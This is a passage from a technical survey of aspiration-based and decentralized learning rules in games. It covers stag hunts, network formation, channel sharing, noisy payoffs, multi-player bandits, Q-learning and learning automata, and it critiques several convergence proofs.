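where Δ_max is the largest difference between any two payoffs of the same player. Here Δ_max is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so trembles must be smaller than 0.01/1.6 = 0.00625. The bound comes from a race between the two hunters' aspirations. After an upward tremble at (A,A), the demanding hunter loses at least 0.1s from its aspiration level in each period away from (A,A), so it needs at most ζ/(0.1s) such periods to come back down to 0.5. Meanwhile, the other hunter's level can fall by at most 0.4s per period, or 4ζ in total. With ζ below 0.00625,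 that is less than 0.025, a quarter of the distance from the stag to the hares. The bound is sufficient for the proof, and larger trembles may work too.

Suppose ζ = 0.006, k = 0.2 and s = 0.001. At (B,B), both hunters aspire to 0.4. The row player's aspiration trembles upwards, leaving it slightly dissatisfied, and at some point it switches to A. It now earns 0.1, and the column player earns 0.3. Each period, the row player returns to B with probability 6 per cent, and the column player joins it at A with probability 2 per cent. The column player therefore moves first about one time in four. When it does, both earn 0.5, which is more than either aspires to, so both stay at A.

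The same tremble at (A,A) can also move the players away from it. The row player aspires to just over 0.5, switches to B and earns 0.3, while the column player's payoff drops to 0.1. They may soon reach (B,B), where each earns only 0.4 but still wants about 0.5, so each switches again with a probability of about 2 per cent per period. On average they return to (A,A) after about 80 periods. By then their aspirations have fallen by only about 0.01, which is enough to cancel the tremble but far too little to make 0.4 acceptable. To settle at (B,B), they would have to stay away from (A,A) for many hundreds of periods while their aspirations fell to 0.4.

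A tremble is much more likely to move the hunters from (B,B) to (A,A) than the other way. By a rough calculation with these parameters, a tremble at (B,B) moves them to the stag about 4 per cent of the time, while a tremble at (A,A) moves them to hares well under 0.2 per cent of the time. If trembles are rare enough, the hunters spend well over nine-tenths of their time at (A,A). Most trembles at (B,B) fail because they are so small that the hunter's aspiration sinks back to 0.4 before the pair can move to the stag. With a smaller step size, the hunter stays dissatisfied for longer and nearly every upward tremble succeeds.

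This depends on whether the outcome players have reached by accident has a payoff below their existing aspirations, not on risk dominance. Players who formed their aspirations while hunting stags are dissatisfied with the payoff from hunting hares.

### Building a network

Chasparis and colleagues tried the rule on the network game from the first section, with six nodes in a circle. A node earns 1 for every other node whose messages can reach it and loses 1/8 for each link it sets up. Each node can link only to its two immediate neighbours, so it has four actions (no link, left, right or both), which makes 4,096 possible networks.

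The best networks are the two wheels, one in each direction, in which every node has a single link and receives information from all five others. Each node then earns 5 − 1/8 = 4.875. One worse equilibrium is a line in which every node links to all its neighbours. Every node still receives information from all the others, but the four in the middle have two links each and earn 4.75. No node can drop a link without losing information from at least one other node.

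The simulation used k = 0.2, h = 0.01, ζ = 0.01, and 0.001 for both the step size and the tremble probability. In the run that the paper presents as typical, the nodes played the wheel with a frequency approaching 1, and their aspiration levels converged to 4.875. In a wheel, the distances from the other five nodes to any given node are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 links, which add up to 15. The inverse of the total distance converged to 1/15, which also confirmed the shape of the network.

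The run is encouraging because the theorem doesn't apply to it. The game is not strict, because if one node in a wheel adds a useless second link, that node earns less but the other five still earn 4.875. The parameters were also far from the theorem's order of limits. With six nodes, some node trembles about every 170 periods, while an aspiration level takes about 700 to close half a gap, so the nodes seldom had time to settle completely. But this was one small network, and the paper gives no success rates over repeated runs or comparison with another rule.

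### Taking turns on a shared channel

In some games, reaching a desirable profile is not enough, because players disagree about which one they want. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* studies this problem in common-pool games, where players compete for a resource that only one of them can use at a time. Each player chooses a level, such as the power of a radio transmission, and higher levels cost more. A player succeeds if its level is higher than everyone else's. If players tie for the highest level, nobody succeeds. A player who lets another succeed gets a smaller benefit, but still does better than if nobody had succeeded.

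The desirable profiles are those in which somebody succeeds. The efficiency theorem can rule out collisions, but it still allows a channel that always goes to the same user. Chasparis and colleagues therefore prove a separate fairness result for symmetric games, in which two players who swap actions also swap payoffs and everyone else's payoffs stay the same. Two profiles that differ only by such a swap have exactly the same long-run probability in the finite chain.

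The proof uses the exact tree formula from the first section. Swapping the two players everywhere in any tree rooted at one profile gives a tree rooted at the other. All players follow the same rule with the same parameters, so each transition in the second tree has the same probability as its counterpart in the first. The sums over all trees are therefore equal. This argument does not require a small step size and works in every symmetric game. For a common-pool game that satisfies H1, with small enough trembles, this argument and the efficiency theorem together imply that, as s goes to zero, each of the n players succeeds 1/n of the time and collisions disappear.

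The simulation had two players and four levels, with costs of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Before costs, success was worth 1 and letting the other player succeed was worth 0.8. The other parameters were k = 0.05, h = 0.01, ζ = 0.05 and s = λ = 0.001. As the theorem predicts, each player's share of successes approached one half, and the frequency of collisions approached zero.

The fairness result also solves the earlier problem of the two players who want to choose the same action but disagree about which. They earn 0.6 and 0.4 at one equilibrium and 0.4 and 0.6 at the other, and safe experimentation left them stuck at a profile where both earn nothing. If we relabel each player's actions as "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", the game is symmetric, and it satisfies H1. With aspiration learning, the players will spend half their time at each equilibrium and average 0.5 each.

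| Game | Smallest loss from leaving the desirable set, Δ_min | Largest difference between players at one profile | Hypothesis satisfied | Trembles must be smaller than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.1 | 0.2 | H2 | 0.00625 |
| Two players who disagree | 0.4 | 0.2 | H1 | 0.1 |
| Simulated channel | 0.6 | 0.1 | H1 | 0.25 |

Under H1, the tremble bound is half the difference between the first two numbers. The last row shows that the conflict in the simulation was mild, since a player who gave way received 0.8 of the value of success before costs. On a real channel, a user who waits may gain little more than one whose message collides. H1 then fails because the winner's payoff is too far above everyone else's. The theorem therefore guarantees fair sharing mainly when players lose little by giving way.

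It also counts wasteful successes as desirable. In the simulated game, if one player transmits at the second-lowest level and the other at the lowest, their payoffs total 1.7. If they use the two highest levels, they still avoid a collision, but the total is only 1.3. The theorem does not favour the profile with the higher total.

Fairness holds over the long run rather than from one period to the next. As trembles become rare, the players stay longer and longer at one profile before moving to another, so one of two people sharing a radio channel might wait a long time for a turn.

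### Players with different temperaments

Equal shares depend on a symmetric game and on players who learn in the same way. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) studies what happens when these conditions don't hold. One player proposes how to divide a surplus. A high offer gives both players 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The players follow essentially the same aspiration rule, with more freedom in how trembles are distributed.

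The efficiency result still holds: as trembles become rare and aspirations adjust more slowly, the players spend almost no time at the outcome where both get nothing. But which efficient division they reach depends on the trembles, even in the limit. If trembles at the equal division are large enough to upset it, while those at the unequal division are too small to upset that one, the players will spend nearly all their time at the unequal division. If the sizes are reversed, they will spend nearly all their time at the equal one. When trembles of every size are possible at both, the players keep moving between the two.

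Napel also simulated the game with settings well away from the limit. Each player trembled in 5 per cent of periods, and each new payoff had a weight of 20 per cent in the player's aspiration level. The players still failed to agree in only 1.5 per cent of periods. The proposer made a high offer in 62 per cent of periods, and the responder accepted a low one in 37 per cent. These frequencies give average payoffs of about 2.3 for the proposer and 1.6 for the responder.

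When Napel varied one player's parameters at a time, that player did better if its aspirations adjusted more slowly and if it was more likely to repeat its action when badly dissatisfied. While both players are holding out for more than they can jointly get, the one who gives in first usually gets the worse division. A player also did better with larger and more frequent trembles. An upward tremble makes it challenge a division it dislikes, and a downward tremble at a division it likes usually has no effect because the other player never notices it. Players who can choose their own parameters therefore have a reason to pick ones that undo the equal split. When both became more stubborn, they failed to agree more often and their combined payoff fell.

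## When payoffs are noisy

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that an action profile gives each player the same payoff every time. In practice, gusts change a turbine's output and accidents change a driver's travel time. Each player then receives its true payoff plus a random error that averages zero.

Such errors are noise in payoffs, whereas experiments and trembling hands are noise in actions. An experiment changes the other players' payoffs, and the designer can make experiments as rare as a theorem requires. A measurement error misleads only the player who receives it, but it occurs in every period, and shrinking ε does not remove it.

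### How each kind of standard fails

Under the two-mood rule, a content player is certain to stay content only if its payoff exactly equals its baseline. Suppose both stag hunters are content at (A,A) and their payoffs of 0.5 arrive as 0.5003 or 0.4998. Two draws from a continuous distribution never coincide, however small the errors, so each hunter stores the new payoff as its baseline and decides again whether to be content. At ε = 0.01, it becomes discontent with probability 90 per cent each period. The hunters then spend about 25 per cent of their time at (A,A), no more than if they chose actions at random with equal probability, compared with 61 per cent without noise. A smaller ε worsens the problem because players become harder to satisfy. At ε = 0.0001, the probability of discontent is 99 per cent.

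The hopeful and watchful moods help little because they protect a player from a disturbance that lasts one period, while noise comes in every period. If a content player's baseline equals its true payoff, about half its payoffs fall below the baseline and half above. Two low payoffs in a row make the player discontent, and two high ones in a row inflate its baseline. One of these happens within three periods on average.

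When payoff errors are small and bounded, a simple fix is to treat nearby payoffs as equal. If no error exceeds v, two readings of the same payoff differ by at most 2v, while readings of payoffs more than 4v apart always differ by more than 2v. But the designer must know v and the smallest gap between payoffs, and normally distributed errors are unbounded.

Safe experimentation has a different problem, because its baseline payoff can only rise. Suppose the other players' actions are fixed, action X pays 0.5 plus or minus at most 0.1, and action Y pays 0.4 plus or minus at most 0.3. If Y once pays 0.65, the player stores Y as the baseline action and 0.65 as the baseline payoff. X can never pay more than 0.6, so the player keeps Y for good, even though X pays more on average. If errors are unbounded, any record can be broken, but this may take a long time. If both actions have normally distributed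 errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the record after 10,000 periods of Y is typically near 0.79, and X beats that about once in 450 tries.

A lucky reading does not affect simple experimentation for long, but the rule still compares one reading with another. At (A,A), a hunter who tries B loses 0.2, but with the same normal errors, B looks better in about 8 per cent of tries. A single experiment can therefore move play away from an equilibrium that should take two experiments to leave. This mistake could not happen if the errors were always smaller than 0.1.

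Using an aspiration level reduces the problem but does not remove it. With a step size of 0.001 and the same errors, the level varies by only about 0.002. But the player compares each payoff with that level, and about half fall short. With k = 0.2, a settled hunter switches with a probability of about 0.8 per cent per period, so one of the two leaves (A,A) roughly every 60 periods. Without noise, neither would leave until an aspiration level trembled. A smaller step size steadies the level but does not reduce the shortfalls, and the efficiency proof requires them to die away.

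*On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* studies another family of learning rules and finds that, even with noisy payoffs, strict equilibria, where any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff, remain stable and attract play. However, both stag-hunt equilibria are strict, so this result gives no reason to expect the better one over the other.

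### Sample experimentation: comparing averages

The third rule of Marden and colleagues, sample experimentation, uses average payoffs instead of single ones. Each player starts with a random baseline action and then repeats four steps.

1. For a phase of m periods, the player keeps its baseline action fixed. In each period it plays that action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries one of its other actions, chosen at random.
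2. At the end of the phase, it calculates its average payoff from each action it played.
3. It lists the actions whose average beat the baseline action's average by at least a tolerance δ.
4. If the list is empty, it keeps its baseline action. If not, it still keeps that action with probability ω, its *inertia*, and otherwise adopts a random action from the list.

The theorem covers all weakly acyclic games. Errors must be independent from period to period and average zero, but they need not be bounded. Let α be a number smaller than the gap between any two different payoffs of the same player. The tolerance δ must lie between 0 and α, the inertia must lie between 0 and 1, and experiments must be rare enough that

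1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ < min{(α − δ)/4, δ/4, 1 − p}.

The left side is the probability that at least one of the n players experiments in a given period. If the phases are long enough, the players choose a pure Nash equilibrium with probability at least p in every sufficiently late period.

The probability of experimenting, ε, must be small compared with the gaps between payoffs because a partner's experiments bias a player's average payoff. A hunter whose partner plays A but experiments with probability ε earns 0.5 − 0.4ε from A on average. Longer phases remove the random error in the hunter's payoff estimates, but not this bias. In the stag hunt, where α is about 0.1, ε must stay below roughly 0.6 per cent when δ = 0.05.

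Under these conditions, each player's list almost always contains exactly that player's true better replies. The baseline actions then follow a process in which players switch to better replies but sometimes keep their current action. This inertia prevents two hunters at (A,B) from switching simultaneously forever. In a weakly acyclic game, the process reaches an equilibrium and stays there. It can be either of the two equilibria, so the hunters may still end up hunting hares.

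The phases may have to be very long. Marden and colleagues repeated their simulation of a thousand drivers, adding an error with a standard deviation of about 0.32 to each delay. They ran about 60 phases of 500,000 rounds each, or 30 million rounds in all. Noise disturbed the drivers less than under simple experimentation, although most drivers took the equilibrium route under both rules.

Even these phases were too short to measure delays precisely. A driver tries each of the three other routes about 400 times per phase, which leaves a typical error of 0.016 in each average, nearly eight times the tolerance of 0.002. Reducing that error to 0.001 would take phases of about 120 million rounds. The simulation also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. One extra vehicle changes a delay by only 0.001, so δ is larger than α, and with a thousand drivers somebody experiments in 92 per cent of rounds.

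The proof also requires a shared clock, so that all players start and end their phases together and nobody changes their baseline action while others are measuring. Marden and colleagues argue that inertia makes this unnecessary, because there is always some chance that everyone stays put long enough for a player to measure accurately. But that chance can be tiny. With the simulation's inertia of 0.85, the probability that players who have all found better actions all stay put is 20 per cent for ten players and about one in 11 million for a hundred.

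In *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, Chasparis (2025) objects that such phases may be undesirable in a fully distributed system and proposes automata that filter noise without them. Researchers on bandit problems had already adapted the two-mood rule to noisy rewards, though Chasparis calls sample experimentation the only earlier treatment of noise in aspiration-based learning.

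### Game of Thrones: estimate first, then learn

A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines, or *arms*, whose average rewards the player does not know. In the multi-player version, each of N players pulls one of M arms every turn, where M is at least N. The same arm may be worth different amounts to different players, and players who choose the same arm collide and receive nothing. The arms can represent radio channels, whose quality depends on where the user is. The players try to find the assignment of arms with the largest total average reward. *Regret* is how much less reward they receive than if they had used that assignment from the start.

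Bistritz and Leshem (2018), in *Game of Thrones*, solve this problem without communication. Each epoch k of their algorithm has three phases. The constants c₁, c₂, c₃ and γ can be any positive numbers.

1. **Exploration**, c₁k^γ turns. Players pull arms at random. Each averages its rewards from each arm, leaving out the zeros, which indicate collisions.
2. **Game of Thrones**, c₂k^γ turns. Players follow a variant of the two-mood rule in which the estimated averages serve as payoffs.
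3. **Exploitation**, c₃2^k turns. Each player keeps pulling the arm it played most often while content in the recent Game of Thrones phases.

Noise cannot change a player's mood in the second phase, because the player checks only whether its reward is zero. If the reward is not zero, the player ignores the amount and uses its estimate for that arm, which stays fixed throughout the phase. Rewards have a continuous distribution, so a zero always means a collision. They can also be unbounded, as normally distributed rewards are.

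The mood rule itself needed changes, because the bandit game is not interdependent. Two players who collide get nothing, whatever the players on other arms do. A content player now stays content if it repeats its baseline action without colliding. Otherwise, it becomes content with probability

(u/u_max) · ε^(u_max − u),

where u is its estimate for the arm, or zero after a collision, and u_max is its estimate for its best arm. A player who collides is therefore certain to become discontent. A discontent player picks arms at random and soon collides with others, so discontent spreads without interdependence. As under the original rule, the acceptance probabilities multiply, which favours the assignment with the largest total. If ε is small enough, the players spend more than half their time there, and each can identify its own arm by counting.

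The total regret over T turns is of order (log T)^(1+γ). Exploitation phases double in length, so only about log T epochs fit into T turns, and the kth epoch adds a learning phase with length of order k^γ. Exploiting the wrong assignment doesn't change the order of the total, because the probability of doing so eventually shrinks faster than the exploitation phases grow. No algorithm can do better than order log T, even with a single player, so the bound is nearly the best possible.

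In one simulation, three players faced these average rewards, and each reading had an error with a standard deviation of 0.22:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **Player 2** | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| **Player 3** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

All three players prefer arm 3. The best assignment gives arm 3 to player 1, arm 2 to player 2 and arm 1 to player 3, for a total reward of 1.55. After the second epoch, the players used this assignment in every exploitation phase of all 100 runs. With this simulation's phase lengths, the first eight epochs contain about 52,000 turns of learning and about three million of exploitation. With five players and random average rewards, total reward soon exceeded 90 per cent of the optimum.

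Bistritz and Leshem varied ε over several orders of magnitude, and the results hardly changed. This may be partly because they chose the constant c so that each Game of Thrones phase had about two experiments regardless of ε.

The method works because a player needs to estimate only M numbers. Estimating a turbine's payoffs first would not work, because its output at a given setting depends on what all the other turbines are doing.

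### When sharing an arm still pays something

On a real channel, users who collide may get a slower connection rather than none, so a player can no longer detect a collision by looking for zeros. *Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Zero Rewards on Collisions* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2019) therefore has players estimate each arm's average reward for every possible number of users. In the learning phase, a player holds its chosen arm for a block of turns, averages the rewards, and uses the estimate closest to that average as its payoff.

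Each block must be long enough that the probability of a misreading is at most ε^c, the probability of an experiment. Misreadings can then be treated as rare events in the resistance calculation, and the welfare-maximizing assignment remains the only stable one. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε^c. For rewards between 0 and 1 whose possible averages are 0.2 apart, a standard bound gives blocks of about 500 turns when the probability of an experiment is one in 10,000, and fewer than 1,000 turns when it is one in 100 million.

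The regret is again of order (log T)^(1+γ), but the players need a common clock and individual identity numbers. Magesh and Veeravalli suggest that a mobile network operator could supply both over a low-capacity side channel.

The best later bounds come from algorithms that don't use moods. *A Practical Algorithm for Multiplayer Bandits when Arm Means Vary Among Players* (2019) adds explicit communication phases and achieves regret of order log T if the best assignment is unique. Players in algorithms of this kind still see only their own rewards, but they can signal to each other by colliding on purpose, using a code agreed in advance. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Bandits with Parsimonious Hints* (2025) lists a 2021 bound of order N²M log T as the best known.

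Deliberate interference is harder to handle than random noise. A jammed channel pays zero, just as a collision does, so an attacker who strikes during the Game of Thrones phases can make the players settle on the wrong assignment. *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) removes the payoff test for content players, so a content player who repeats its baseline action ignores its reward and learns that something is wrong from one-bit messages about the others' moods. Regret is of order (log T)^(1+γ) + W, where W is the number of turns with an attack.

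Another recent paper, *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025), studies players who join and leave at different times and share no clock. Its model is simpler in other ways, since players see collisions directly and the number of active players never exceeds half the number of arms.

### Q-learning when the game itself changes

In a *stochastic game*, the players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the state of the world, which determines the game they play next. A player chooses a *policy*, which assigns an action to each state. This literature usually has players minimize costs instead of maximizing payoffs. Even if a player measures every cost exactly, its total cost under the same policies varies, because the state changes at random. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019) explain in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*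 that this makes baseline, mood and aspiration rules hard to extend to stochastic games, because one period's cost is weak evidence of how good a policy is, and evaluating a policy takes time.

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, use long phases to solve the problem. Each player observes the state, its own actions and its own costs, and need not know that other players exist. During a phase everyone keeps its policy fixed, so each player faces an environment whose rules don't change. It can then use Q-learning, a standard method for a single decision-maker. For every state x and action u, the player stores an estimate Q(x,u) of the long-run cost of taking u now and acting optimally afterwards. After paying a cost c and arriving in state x′, it updates that estimate:

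Q(x,u) ← Q(x,u) + s · [c + β · min Q(x′,v) − Q(x,u)].

The minimum is over the actions v available in x′, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future costs.

At the end of the phase, the player uses these estimates to judge whether its policy is close to a best reply to the others' policies. If it is, the player keeps it; otherwise, the player either keeps it anyway, through inertia, or switches to a policy that looks like a best reply. The idea is the same as in sample experimentation, but with long-run costs instead of average payoffs. Policies converge to an equilibrium with probability one in games that are weakly acyclic over policies, where weak acyclicity is defined with best replies instead of better replies. The main example is teams, whose members all have the same costs.

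Even a team can get stuck in an equilibrium far worse than its optimum. To address this, Yongacoglu and colleagues had each player use a limited number of its most recent noisy scores to estimate the lowest cost it could achieve, and treat that estimate as its aspiration. Because old scores drop out, a lucky score doesn't affect the aspiration forever, as it would in safe experimentation, which keeps an all-time record. The algorithm leads to optimal policies in teams, and also in games where every player strictly prefers the same set of joint policies to all others. If the designer knows cost levels that separate the optimal policies from the rest, players can use those as fixed aspirations, and play converges with probability one.

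Players can learn here without a shared clock. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) drops the common phases in weakly acyclic stochastic games and instead relies on players holding their policies long enough for others to learn from them. Although this still constrains players' timing, it weakens Chasparis's more general claim, in his 2026 revision, that aspiration-based learning needs some form of coordination to deal with noise.

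In *Generalizing Better Response Paths and Weakly Acyclic Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues (2024) relax the other main requirement, which concerns the game. They let players try other strategies whenever they are not playing a best reply. This opens paths to equilibrium that best replies alone do not provide. In the three-action game where simple experimentation failed, the column player is not playing a best reply at (A,A), so it may try C. The row player's best reply is then also C, which takes them to the equilibrium.

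## Aspiration-based learning automata: filtering noise through gradual strategies

The methods of the last section handle noise mainly by having players keep their choices fixed for a while and average their payoffs. Learning automata don't need these phases, because each payoff shifts the probabilities in a player's strategy x only slightly, so one lucky payoff can't change behaviour much. The basic version, perturbed learning automata, is the reinforcement rule from the first section, which leaves the players in the stag hunt at (B,B), where both hunt hares. Chasparis added an aspiration level in 2018 to correct this, and changed the rule again in two papers of November 2025, one of which he revised in August 2026.

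### The rule

A player chooses its action and trembles as under the plain rule. It then receives a payoff u, possibly with an error, and takes three steps.

1. It compares u with its aspiration level ρ. If u is at least ρ, the aspiration factor φ equals u. If u falls short, φ is u − c(ρ − u) or a small floor h, whichever is larger.
2. It updates its strategy by the plain rule's formula, with φ in place of u: x ← x + s · φ · (e − x), where e again stands for playing the chosen action for certain.
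3. It moves its aspiration level to ρ + s · ν · (u − ρ).

The constant c sets how steeply a shortfall reduces φ. The number ν must shrink to zero along with the step size s (for example, ν = s) so that the aspiration level moves much more slowly than the strategy.

Suppose a hunter aspires to 0.5 and is equally likely to play either action, with s = 0.1, c = 2 and h = 0.004. If the hunter plays an action and receives a payoff of 0.3, the plain rule raises the probability of that action from 0.5 to 0.515, while the rule with the aspiration factor raises it only to 0.5002.

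An automaton always becomes a little more likely to repeat the action it has just played. Dissatisfaction makes this increase smaller but never reverses it, whereas in aspiration learning a dissatisfied player switched to another action. Once an automaton plays one action with near certainty, it keeps doing so even if the other players ruin its payoff, and only a tremble makes it try something else.

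In the 2018 version, the aspiration level moved faster than the strategy. Chasparis reversed this in November 2025 so that players would remember their earlier payoffs for longer. If a player repeats a worse action many times in a row, a fast aspiration level soon falls to the new payoff, and the player no longer finds the action unsatisfactory.

### From trembles to a finite chain

Theorem 1 covers every game with positive payoffs. As in aspiration learning, play without trembles always settles on one action profile, and very rare trembles turn the process into a finite chain that jumps between these settled states. Play settles because, while the players repeat a profile, each player's probability of choosing a different action is multiplied by at most 1 − sh each period.

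The jumps are simpler than in aspiration learning because each one changes only one player's action. When one player trembles, the others keep playing their settled actions whatever happens to their payoffs, so discontent cannot spread as it does under the mood rules.

Chasparis bases part of the proof on the claim that the process has the strong Feller property, the same claim that undermined the 1998 proof for aspiration learning. The claim is false here too, because a player whose strategy is exactly pure keeps it pure unless the player trembles, while a player whose strategy is almost pure never reaches an exactly pure one in a single step. The error seems harmless, because the ordinary Feller property is enough to guarantee a long-run distribution, and Chasparis showed in 2018 that the earlier version has that property.

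By Theorem 2, the stable states are those whose trees have the least total resistance, counting only moves by one player at a time. The resistance of a transition is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it grows without limit as the step size shrinks.

Lemmas 6 and 7 give the resistances. Suppose a player settled on one action trembles and plays another, which gives a payoff of u′. The player's probability of playing the new action rises from zero to su′. If the player draws that action again, the probability rises to 1 − (1 − su′)², and so on. The chance of drawing the new action every time from then on is the product of all these probabilities, which is roughly exp(−π²/(6su′)) for small s. Lemma 6 uses this as the probability of a *satisfactory* move, one that raises the mover's payoff. Lemma 7 has the same formula for an *unsatisfactory* move, with h in place of u′. Dividing both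 resistances by π²/(6s) gives 1/u′ for a satisfactory move and 1/h for an unsatisfactory one.

### The stag hunt

Under the plain rule, every move costs 1/u′, whether or not it is an improvement. The table gives the costs for both rules. Moves through (B,A) cost the same by symmetry.

| Move | Mover's payoff | Cost, plain rule | Cost, with aspiration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,B) to (A,A) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
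| (A,B) to (B,B) | 0.1 to 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (A,A) to (A,B) | 0.5 to 0.3 | 3.33 | 1/h |
| (B,B) to (A,B) | 0.4 to 0.1 | 10 | 1/h |

In the tree rooted at (A,A) with the smallest total, both mixed profiles lead directly to (A,A), and (B,B) leads to one of them. Under the plain rule, the total is 2 + 2 + 10 = 14. In the corresponding tree rooted at (B,B), one mixed profile leads to (A,A), which leads to the other mixed profile, which leads to (B,B). This total is 2 + 3.33 + 2.5 = 7.83, so the plain rule selects the hare outcome, (B,B), by a wide margin. With the aspiration factor, the totals are 1/h + 4 for (A,A) and 1/h + 4.5 for (B,B), so the rule selects the stag outcome, (A,A).

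Chasparis proves this result for all symmetric two-by-two games in which (A,A) and (B,B) are both strict equilibria, (A,A) gives the higher payoff, and all payoffs are positive. He allows any positive c, but that cannot be right, because with a tiny c the rule is almost the same as the plain one. A hunter who strays from (A,A) stays at the floor only if c is at least (0.3 − h)/0.2, or about 1.5.

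He also concludes that, under the plain rule, an equilibrium must be risk-dominant to be stable. His own costs contradict this in some games. Suppose two stag hunters earn 0.9 each and two hare hunters earn 0.5 each, but when only one player hunts stag, that player earns 0.1 and the hare hunter earns 0.4. A player who switches alone loses 0.5 at (A,A) and 0.4 at (B,B), so (A,A) is risk-dominant. But the tree for (A,A) costs 12.2 and the tree for (B,B) costs 5.6, mainly because 1/u′ is large for the payoff of 0.1.

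### Weakly acyclic games and the action functional

The earlier guarantee for plain automata covered coordination games. Theorem 3 uses the aspiration factor to extend it to weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs, provided that a player who alone changes action, moving play from an equilibrium to a non-equilibrium, always ends up strictly worse off. The floor h must be smaller than every payoff. As the step size goes to zero first and h second, only pure Nash equilibria are stable.

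Like the proof for simple experimentation, this proof rearranges trees. It replaces an exit from an equilibrium, which has a cost of 1/h, with an improvement path that contains only satisfactory moves. When h is small enough, the saving exceeds the largest possible cost of the new moves. Mutual defection therefore remains the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma, provided we add a constant to make all its payoffs positive.

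Theorem 4 is meant to choose among equilibria. It uses graphs with one arrow from each non-equilibrium profile to a better reply, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to an equilibrium. The *aspiration action functional* of such a graph is the sum of 1/u′ over its arrows, multiplied by π²/(6s). By the theorem, the stable equilibria are among those where the arrows end in the graph with the smallest functional. In the stag hunt, the sum is 4 for the graph that sends both mixed profiles to (A,A) and at least 4.5 for every other graph.

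The functional measures how high the players' payoffs are on the way to an equilibrium, so its value can differ between two equilibria with identical payoffs. Chasparis therefore guarantees Pareto-efficient equilibria only if the minimum-weight graph leads to them. He expects this when the players' interests are sufficiently aligned, but does not define "sufficiently".

The game in which catching a stag takes three hunters shows that perfect alignment at the best profile is not enough to select it. The game meets all the theorem's conditions, and the minimum-weight graph has arrows ending at both equilibria. When all three hunt the stag, one unsatisfactory move takes play out of that equilibrium, since the other two then gain by switching to hares one after the other. To move from hares to the stag, two hunters in turn must accept 0.1 instead of 0.4 before the third gains by joining them.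 The tree for hares has weight 1/h + 14 and the tree for the stag has weight 2/h + 11, so the hare equilibrium is selected for every permitted h.

Theorem 4 does not account for this because its proof allows only one unsatisfactory move for each equilibrium other than the root. Making each hunter's catch depend slightly on the others solved the problem for the efficient four-mood rule, but it does not help here because automata do not start searching when their payoffs fall.

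### When a run is interrupted

Lemma 6 has a more serious flaw, because it counts only unbroken runs of the new action. A player who goes back to the old action can still draw the new one later, since each play of the old action multiplies the new action's probability by only 1 − su, where u is the old action's payoff. When these later chances are added up, one play of the new action leads on average to about u′/u further plays, where u′ is the new action's payoff. If u′ is larger than u, each play leads on average to more than one further play, so the new action has a good chance of taking over however small the step size is.

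At (A,B), the column hunter earns 0.3 from B and trembles onto A, which pays 0.5. Each play of A leads to 1.67 further plays of A on average, and a standard calculation for such branching processes gives A a 68 per cent chance of taking over. At s = 0.1, the chance of an unbroken run is about one in eight trillion. The row hunter earns 0.1 from A and 0.4 from B, so B has a 98 per cent chance of taking over, even though this is the harder of the two moves under Lemma 6.

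Satisfactory moves therefore add nothing to the action in the limit, and the action functional cannot determine which equilibrium is selected. Theorem 3 still holds, because leaving an equilibrium still adds to the action. A play that earns only the floor leads to just h/u further plays, so taking over requires a highly unusual run, and Lemma 7 is roughly right when h is far below the payoffs. The three-hunter result also holds, because it depends on the number of unsatisfactory moves.

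Players in the two-player game also still choose the stag, but for a different reason. The outcome depends on which equilibrium is harder to leave. Under the plain rule, a stray play leads to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 further plays at (A,A) and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 at (B,B), so (B,B) is harder to leave. With the floor, these numbers become h/0.5 and h/0.4, so (A,A) is slightly harder to leave. The aspiration factor removes the reward of 0.3 for a hunter who abandons the stag, which makes the equilibrium with the higher payoff the harder one to leave.

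### What the simulations test

In the stag-hunt simulations where (A,A) stayed rare under the plain rule, Chasparis also tried the new one. All payoffs were again multiplied by ten. He set s = ν = 0.06, h = λ = 0.04 and c = 30, and ran ten simulations for each length. With the aspiration factor, he reports that its frequency goes to one as the runs get longer, and that the hunters often reach it early. (With 4 per cent trembles, the frequency cannot really exceed about 96 per cent.)

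These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use the rule, but they do not confirm the theorem. By Lemma 7, the probability that a single tremble at (B,B) takes over is below 10⁻²⁹⁰ with these settings, so no simulation will ever show it happening. However, both hunters tremble onto A in the same period about once in 2,500 periods. Each then earns 5, which is more than it aspires to, and its probability of playing A rises from almost zero to about 30 per cent. By a rough estimate, one in seven of these double trembles brings the pair to the stag.

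Joint trembles do not move the hunters in the other direction, from (A,A) to (B,B). Two hunters who tremble onto B at (A,A) earn 4 each, which is less than they aspire to, so each hunter's probability of playing B rises by only 0.24 percentage points. In the theorem's limit, trembles are so rare that two never coincide, so joint trembles do not affect the analysis.

The 2018 analysis did rely on joint trembles. Chasparis treated lone trembles as part of ordinary play and let the chain jump only when at least two players trembled at once. He claimed that only payoff-dominant equilibria are stable in coordination games without noise, but he only sketched the proof. In his simulation of the same stag hunt, with s = 0.0001, ν = 0.001 and h = λ = 0.01, the plain rule led to (B,B) and the new rule led to (A,A).

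The second test is a load-balancing game, in which computing tasks choose which processor core to run on. A task can measure its own speed but has no information about the cores' speeds or the other tasks' demands. Each core divides its capacity among its tasks in proportion to their weights. Whenever a task gains by moving, it ends up on a core with a lower load than the one it left, so improvement paths always end and the game is weakly acyclic.

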